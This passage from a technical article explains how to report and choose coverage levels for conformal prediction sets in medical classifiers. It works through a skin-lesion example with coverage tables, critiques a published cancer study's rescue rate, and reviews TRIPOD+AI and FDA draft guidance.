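For a worst-case user, α is the share of cases in which the guaranteed value may not hold. Lowering α makes the guarantee more reliable but reduces the guaranteed value. For the patient above, requiring 95% coverage instead of 80% reduces it from 10 to 4. Someone choosing α has to decide whether the extra reliability is worth that loss.

The trials don't show which α is best for users who only want the right label. Cresswell's first trial used miss rates of 6.5%, 8.5% and 2.1%, but these came from the coverage of the three-label lists and differed between tasks. No task compared several values of α with the same model and score.

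The trade-off is easiest to calculate when people must choose from the set. Their accuracy is then

accuracy = coverage × share of covered cases in which they pick the true label.

If coverage is 90% and people pick the true label from 75% of the sets that contain it, accuracy is 67.5%. Raising coverage to 95% improves accuracy only if people still pick the true label from more than about 71% of the sets that contain it, and larger sets could easily push the share below that. If people may also answer from outside the set, the developer has to count their correct answers from outside it too.

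Zhang and colleagues describe an experiment by Straitouri and Rodriguez, with 16 possible labels, that compared requiring people to choose from the prediction set with letting them choose a label outside it. The results suggest that people do better when they must choose from the set, provided the model is well calibrated. But their accuracy then can't exceed the set's coverage, because even an expert who recognises that the right diagnosis is missing can't choose it. A hospital would therefore need a lower α if it required doctors to choose from the set than if it let them override it.

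Hullman and colleagues warn against applying the best coverage level from one experiment to other tasks. Participants in these trials were members of the public recruited online, and most of the tasks needed no specialist training. A developer choosing α for radiologists should test several values with radiologists, on cases typical of their work, and weight errors by how serious they are.

Average set size is a reasonable first guide when the model, task and coverage are the same. It can't replace a test with people, because two methods with the same average can differ in how many singletons they return. For example, one might always return two labels, while the other returns one label half the time and three otherwise. People in the trials were most accurate with singletons, but whether the second method is better also depends on how often its singletons are wrong.

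## A worked report of coverage and size

Few developers can run a trial with doctors before publishing a method, so most readers have to judge it by the reported figures. Suppose a developer builds a classifier that sorts photographs of skin lesions into five diagnoses. The developer sets a 90% coverage target, calibrates on 500 cases, tests on another 1,000, and gets these results.

| Labels in the set | Sets | Sets with the true label | Coverage | 95% interval |
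|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 620 | 577 | 93.1% | 91.1% to 95.1% |
| 2 | 180 | 147 | 81.7% | 76.0% to 87.3% |
| 3 | 80 | 58 | 72.5% | 62.7% to 82.3% |
| 5 (full set) | 120 | 120 | 100% | – |
| All | 1,000 | 902 | 90.2% | 88.4% to 92.0% |

No set was empty, and none had four labels. The average size is

(620 × 1 + 180 × 2 + 80 × 3 + 120 × 5) / 1,000 = 1.82 labels.

Without the full sets, which cannot miss, coverage is 782/880, or 88.9%, and the average size is 1.39.

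### Decisions based on the headline and on the table

Suppose a clinic uses the sets to rule out diagnoses, and will act on a type of set without review if at most 10% of those sets omit the true diagnosis. If it knows only the headline "90% coverage", it will act on every set that rules something out. The 120 full sets rule out nothing, so a dermatologist has to see those patients anyway. Of the other 880 sets, 98 (11.1%) omit the true diagnosis. This is slightly over the clinic's limit, though the excess could be chance.

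A clinic with the whole table will act only on the singletons, which are wrong 6.9% of the time. It will also send the patients with two or three labels to the dermatologist, which adds 260 reviews and could catch up to 55 missed diagnoses. The average size of 1.82 would not have led to this decision, because it makes two labels seem typical when 62% of sets have one and 12% have all five.

Splitting the same 1,000 cases by diagnosis and by hospital can change the decision again.

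| Cases | Number | Covered | Coverage | 95% interval | Average size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nevus | 500 | 470 | 94.0% | 91.9% to 96.1% | 1.50 |
| Benign keratosis | 200 | 178 | 89.0% | 84.7% to 93.3% | 1.90 |
| Basal cell carcinoma | 150 | 135 | 90.0% | 85.2% to 94.8% | 2.10 |
| Melanoma | 100 | 79 | 79.0% | 71.0% to 87.0% | 2.55 |
| Dermatofibroma | 50 | 40 | 80.0% | 68.9% to 91.1% | 2.40 |
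| Hospital A | 700 | 637 | 91.0% | 88.9% to 93.1% | 1.70 |
| Hospital B | 300 | 265 | 88.3% | 84.7% to 92.0% | 2.10 |

The sets omit 21 of the 100 melanomas. If 12 of those patients got a single benign label, a clinic that acts on all singletons would send home 12% of its melanoma patients. The clinic should ask the developer for a separate melanoma threshold, or have a dermatologist check the benign singletons too. The difference between the hospitals is less worrying. Hospital B's patients get larger sets, but the 2.7-point coverage gap could be due to chance.

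### How precise the coverage figure is

With m independent test cases, the standard error of the measured coverage is

√(coverage × (1 − coverage) / m) = √(0.902 × 0.098 / 1,000) = 0.94 percentage points.

The 95% interval runs from 88.4% to 92.0%, or 1.96 standard errors on each side of the estimate. Narrowing it to one percentage point on each side would take about 3,500 test cases.

This interval describes one classifier with one threshold. But chance enters twice, as Boman points out, once through the calibration sample and once through the test sample. With 500 calibration cases, true coverage has a standard deviation of 1.34 points. Combining the two sources gives

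√(1.34² + 0.95²) = 1.64 points.

A correct method would therefore produce a measured coverage between about 86.8% and 93.2% in 95% of such tests. This wider range is appropriate for checking whether the method works as designed, while a clinic about to use this particular threshold needs the narrower interval around 90.2%.

Both calculations assume independent cases. The FDA, the US regulator of medical devices, warns in its January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled devices that confidence intervals are too narrow if they ignore repeated observations of the same patient. Suppose the 1,000 photographs came from 250 patients with four each, and misses within a patient had a correlation of 0.5. The variance would be 1 + 3 × 0.5 = 2.5 times as large, and the interval would run from 87.3% to 93.1%.

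Coverage estimates for subgroups are less precise. *Conditional Coverage Diagnostics for Conformal Prediction* notes that subgroup comparisons need many cases per group and depend heavily on how the groups are defined. At 90% coverage, a 95% interval of plus or minus three percentage points requires about 385 cases per group. If a developer checks ten separate groups that all have exactly 90% coverage, there is a 40% chance that at least one 95% interval will exclude 90%. The developer should therefore name the important groups before the test and report the number of cases in each.

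### The other items of the report

The report also has to describe how the developer obtained the sets.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Score and threshold | LAC, one shared threshold |
| Random numbers | none |
| Target coverage | 90%, fixed in a protocol before the test |
| Calibration cases | 500 patients, one photograph each, hospitals A and B, January to June 2026 |
| Test cases | 1,000 other patients, one photograph each, same hospitals, July to September 2026 |
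| First choice correct | 74.0% |
| Baseline at 90.2% coverage | 3.49 labels |

As with the prompt filter, the baseline replaces a random share of the classifier's first choices with sets of all five labels. Raising coverage from 74.0% to 90.2% this way means replacing 62.3% of them, which gives an average size of 1 + 4 × 0.623 = 3.49 labels. The real sets reach the same coverage with an average of 1.82. Sets built from random scores would average 4.51, but that is too easy a baseline for a classifier that is right 74% of the time. A report should also include an existing method, tested on the same cases.

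The report should also give results for several values of α, so that readers can compare methods at equal coverage:

| α | Coverage | Average size | Full sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 80.4% | 1.21 | 2% |
| 0.10 | 90.2% | 1.82 | 12% |
| 0.05 | 95.3% | 2.60 | 27% |
| 0.01 | 99.1% | 4.05 | 68% |

For example, a competing method that covers 93% with an average of 2.0 labels would be better at that level, because the lesion classifier would need about 2.25 labels, by interpolation. The curve also shows that raising a clinic's coverage target from 90% to 95% would more than double the number of patients with a full set.

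The developer should fix the main α and the rest of the method in advance. If a method's true coverage is 89%, a test on 1,000 cases will show 90% or more about 17% of the time. If a developer tries five such methods and their results are independent, at least one will reach 90% about 60% of the time. The FDA's draft recommends fixing the analysis plan beforehand and not adjusting the model after seeing the test results.

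The source and dates of the calibration cases help a hospital judge whether its own patients are similar and show how old the threshold is. According to the draft, a manufacturer should explain when users need to recalibrate a device and how to tell. For prediction sets, this could mean checking coverage on 200 newly diagnosed patients every year.

The entry on random numbers helps explain differences in size and coverage, such as those between MAPIE's default APS and the randomised version. If a method uses random numbers, the report should include how much the set for one patient changes between runs. The FDA's draft describes repeatability studies, but summarises them by the variation in a continuous output such as a probability. A method that adds randomness only after computing the probabilities would pass such a study even if its sets changed on every run.

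When reporting coverage by set size, the groups need to be chosen carefully. *Conformal Prediction for Distribution-to-Distribution Regression* (2026) sorts the test cases by set size and divides them into groups of roughly equal number. This avoids tiny groups and suits outcomes whose set sizes vary continuously. With five labels, however, it can hide low coverage at a particular size. Four groups of 250 lesions would have coverage of about 93%, 93%, 87% and 88%. The last group would contain all the three-label sets, but also the 120 full sets, which always include the true label and so raise the group's coverage. With so few possible sizes, it is better to give each size its own row.

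### A published report

*Probing, Fusion, and Trustworthiness* (Hu, Tripodi and colleagues, 2026) reports most of the basic figures for four cancer classification tasks. The models used tissue images, gene activity or both. The coverage target was 90%, and the results are averages over several models. Loss of heterozygosity (LOH) is a genetic change in the tumour.

| Task | Coverage | Average size | Singletons | First choice correct | Rescue rate |
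|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer: LOH | 90.2% | 1.99 | 23.6% | 59.6% | 75.7% |
| Breast cancer: subtype | 90.2% | 2.00 | 31.0% | 64.1% | 72.6% |
| Lung cancer: biopsy site | 93.1% | 2.55 | 1.4% | 45.6% | 87.3% |
| Lung cancer: tumour site | 91.5% | 2.51 | 3.3% | 44.4% | 84.8% |

The biopsy-site task has the best coverage, but only 1.4% of its prediction sets contain a single label. The first two rows are less similar than they look, because LOH has three classes and subtype has four. An average set size of two therefore rules out one class for LOH and two for subtype.

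The rescue rate is the share of cases with a wrong first choice in which the set still contains the true label. Hu and colleagues treat it as evidence that the sets provide a meaningful safety net. But if every correct first choice is in its set, the rate follows from two other columns:

rescue rate = (coverage − accuracy) / (1 − accuracy).

This formula reproduces all four published rates. At 90% coverage, a model with 64% accuracy has a rescue rate of 72%, and one with 45% accuracy has a rate of 82%. At the same coverage, then, the less accurate model gets the higher rate. Prediction sets that include every label rescue every case.

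Hu and colleagues link the high coverage for biopsy site to the models' lack of confidence. By the rank argument, low confidence makes sets larger but doesn't by itself raise coverage above the target. Chance is a simpler explanation. The published accuracies for this task are all multiples of 1/176, which suggests a test set of 176 cases. At 90% coverage, the test sample alone would then give a standard error of 2.3 points, so 93.1% is not surprising. Averaging over models that share the same test cases removes little of this error.

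### Whether to report coverage at all

Boman argues for leaving coverage out of the results because only chance or a bug can move it away from the target. This is partly right, since methods should not be ranked by coverage, and one that covers 92% at a 90% target is no better than one that covers 90%. Exchangeability also holds by design in Boman's own benchmark, because the calibration and test images are random splits of the same collection.

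Outside such a benchmark, the assumptions can fail even if the code is correct. Eniolade attributes the collapse in coverage on the Boston kidney patients to a lack of exchangeability, not to a failure of the conformal method. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) likewise treats coverage well below the target as a possible sign that exchangeability has failed. A hospital cannot detect this failure from the set sizes, which stayed small in Boston.

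The code also needs checking, as the software audit showed. Coverage is only a partial test of it, because a badly computed score can still give valid sets. A footnote in Boman's paper says that a bug in the paper's first version made the results for one score, fast gradient, look much worse than they were. Reporting coverage might not have exposed that bug. Manokhin found similar cases in TorchCP, a Python package, where two methods keep their coverage but return far larger sets than the published methods they are named after.

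Tied scores can also make coverage deviate from its target. Boman describes the case where APS leaves out the label's own probability (U = 0), which gives every top-ranked label a score of zero. If the model's accuracy is above 1 − α, the threshold is also zero, and coverage equals accuracy. For ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 with a 90% target, coverage would be 96.9%, and the excess would be due to ties rather than chance or a bug. Boman avoids this by setting U to 0.001.

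A report should include coverage as a check, and compare size only between methods that pass it. The worked report passes, since 90.2% is well inside the range from 86.8% to 93.2%. But a single test of this size would miss a small fault, such as a bug that lowered true coverage by two points, about three times in four. Repeating the calibration on many random splits, as Boman did, is a much more sensitive test of the code, though it does not test whether future patients will resemble the old ones.

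### Combining size and misses in one number

A single score would make it easier to rank classifiers that differ in both coverage and size. Bach (2025), in *A Convex Loss Function for Set Prediction with Optimal Trade-offs*, starts from a simple one:

loss = size of the set + λ × (1 if the set misses the true label, otherwise 0).

Bach also subtracts the size of the full set, which gives that set a loss of zero but doesn't affect the ranking. If size is the number of labels, λ is the number of extra labels that the user would accept to avoid one miss. Adding a label with probability p adds 1 to the loss for size and reduces the expected loss from misses by λp, so the best set contains every label with a probability above 1/λ. This cut-off is 20% when λ = 5 and 5% when λ = 20.

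The average loss is the average set size plus λ times the miss rate. The table compares the lesion classifier with another classifier that has smaller sets and more misses.

| Classifier | Average size | Miss rate | Loss, λ = 5 | Loss, λ = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lesion classifier, 90% target | 1.82 | 9.8% | 2.31 | 3.78 |
| Rival | 1.40 | 16.0% | 2.20 | 4.60 |
| Lesion classifier, 80% target | 1.21 | 19.6% | 2.19 | 5.13 |
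| Lesion classifier, 95% target | 2.60 | 4.7% | 2.84 | 3.54 |

The rival does better at λ = 5, and the lesion classifier with the 90% target does better at λ = 20. The ranking flips at λ = 0.42/0.062, or about 6.8. But the last two rows show that these differences mostly reflect the choice of target. With an 80% target, the lesion classifier would do slightly better than the rival at λ = 5, and at λ = 20 it should use a 95% target. A fair comparison uses the threshold that suits each classifier at the chosen λ, and the developer has to select these thresholds on data other than the test cases.

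The people who bear the consequences should set λ before they see the results. In a clinic, these people are the doctors and patients, who can judge how many extra diagnoses are worth considering to avoid missing one. A developer who chose λ after the test could pick a value that favored either classifier.

A single λ may also be too crude when some misses do more harm than others, or when several labels lead to the same treatment. Bach's framework allows other measures of size, such as the number of different treatments the labels in a set lead to. But the amount each added label contributes to the size must stay the same or fall as the set grows. A measure that counts a review only once the set has two labels breaks this condition, because the first label adds nothing and the second adds a review.

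Bach points out that using the same λ for every input controls only marginal coverage. For example, suppose that in one photograph the most likely diagnosis has a true probability of 96% and the other four have 1% each. In another, the most likely diagnosis has 84% and the other four have 4% each. With λ = 20, both prediction sets contain only the most likely diagnosis, so coverage is 96% for the first photograph and 84% for the second. Bach therefore lets λ vary with the input when the aim is equal coverage for every input.

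To avoid choosing λ during training, Bach adds up the loss over all values of λ. Let t(z) be the value of λ at which label z enters the set. For a case with the true label y, the total is

t(y)²/2 − sum of t(z) over all labels.

The first term is the accumulated penalty for missing y until it enters, and the second is the reduction for leaving labels out. If the true probabilities are known, the best choice is t(z) = 1/p(z), the same cut-off as before. The total is useful for training but would make a poor headline figure. At the optimum, each label contributes −1/(2p) to the expected total, so a label with probability 0.1% counts 500 times as much as one with 50%. Bach mentions that other weightings of λ are possible, but someone would then have to choose the weights.

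### What medical guidelines and regulators require

TRIPOD+AI is a reporting guideline for studies of medical prediction models. Its *TRIPOD+AI Expanded Checklist* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) mentions conformal prediction once, as an example of a way to produce uncertainty intervals for individual predictions. The checklist says that researchers who present such intervals should explain how they produced them. No item requires them to report the coverage or size of the resulting sets, so a study could complete the checklist without giving either.

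The checklist does cover much of the rest of the worked report. Authors should give the dates of data collection, the number of cases in each analysis, the software versions and the location of the study protocol. They should also report every performance measure with a confidence interval, including for important subgroups. But the minimum is discrimination and calibration. Discrimination is how well the model separates patients with and without the outcome, and calibration here means how well the predicted probabilities match the observed frequencies.

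Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models*, recommend four essential items: the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, a calibration plot, a measure of clinical utility such as net benefit, and a plot of the predicted probabilities for each outcome. These items suit models that output probabilities. None would change if a developer replaced every prediction set with the full set of labels, because the probabilities would stay the same.

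The FDA's draft guidance describes information on the uncertainty of a device's outputs as important, and recommends validating every output in a way that suits its type. It lists suitable measures for binary results (such as sensitivity and specificity), risk groups and continuous scores, but none for prediction sets, so a manufacturer would have to propose its own.

Some of the draft's general advice would still improve a report on prediction sets. It says that a point estimate in the main analysis is generally unacceptable without its uncertainty, so "90% coverage" alone would generally not be enough. It also warns about software that discards low-quality images, because these may be the difficult cases. The FDA suggests reporting the share of discarded cases and repeating the analysis as if the model had got all of them wrong. Under that suggestion, a developer who left the 120 full sets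 out of the worked report would give 78.2% (782/1,000) alongside 88.9% (782/880).

In its fiscal 2026 agenda, the FDA put the final version of this guidance on the B-list, the lower of two priority levels. Taylor (2026) reported in October, in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, that the priorities for fiscal 2027 include AI. If they include this document, the FDA could still add prediction sets to the list of outputs and name coverage and the full distribution of set sizes as the measures to report.
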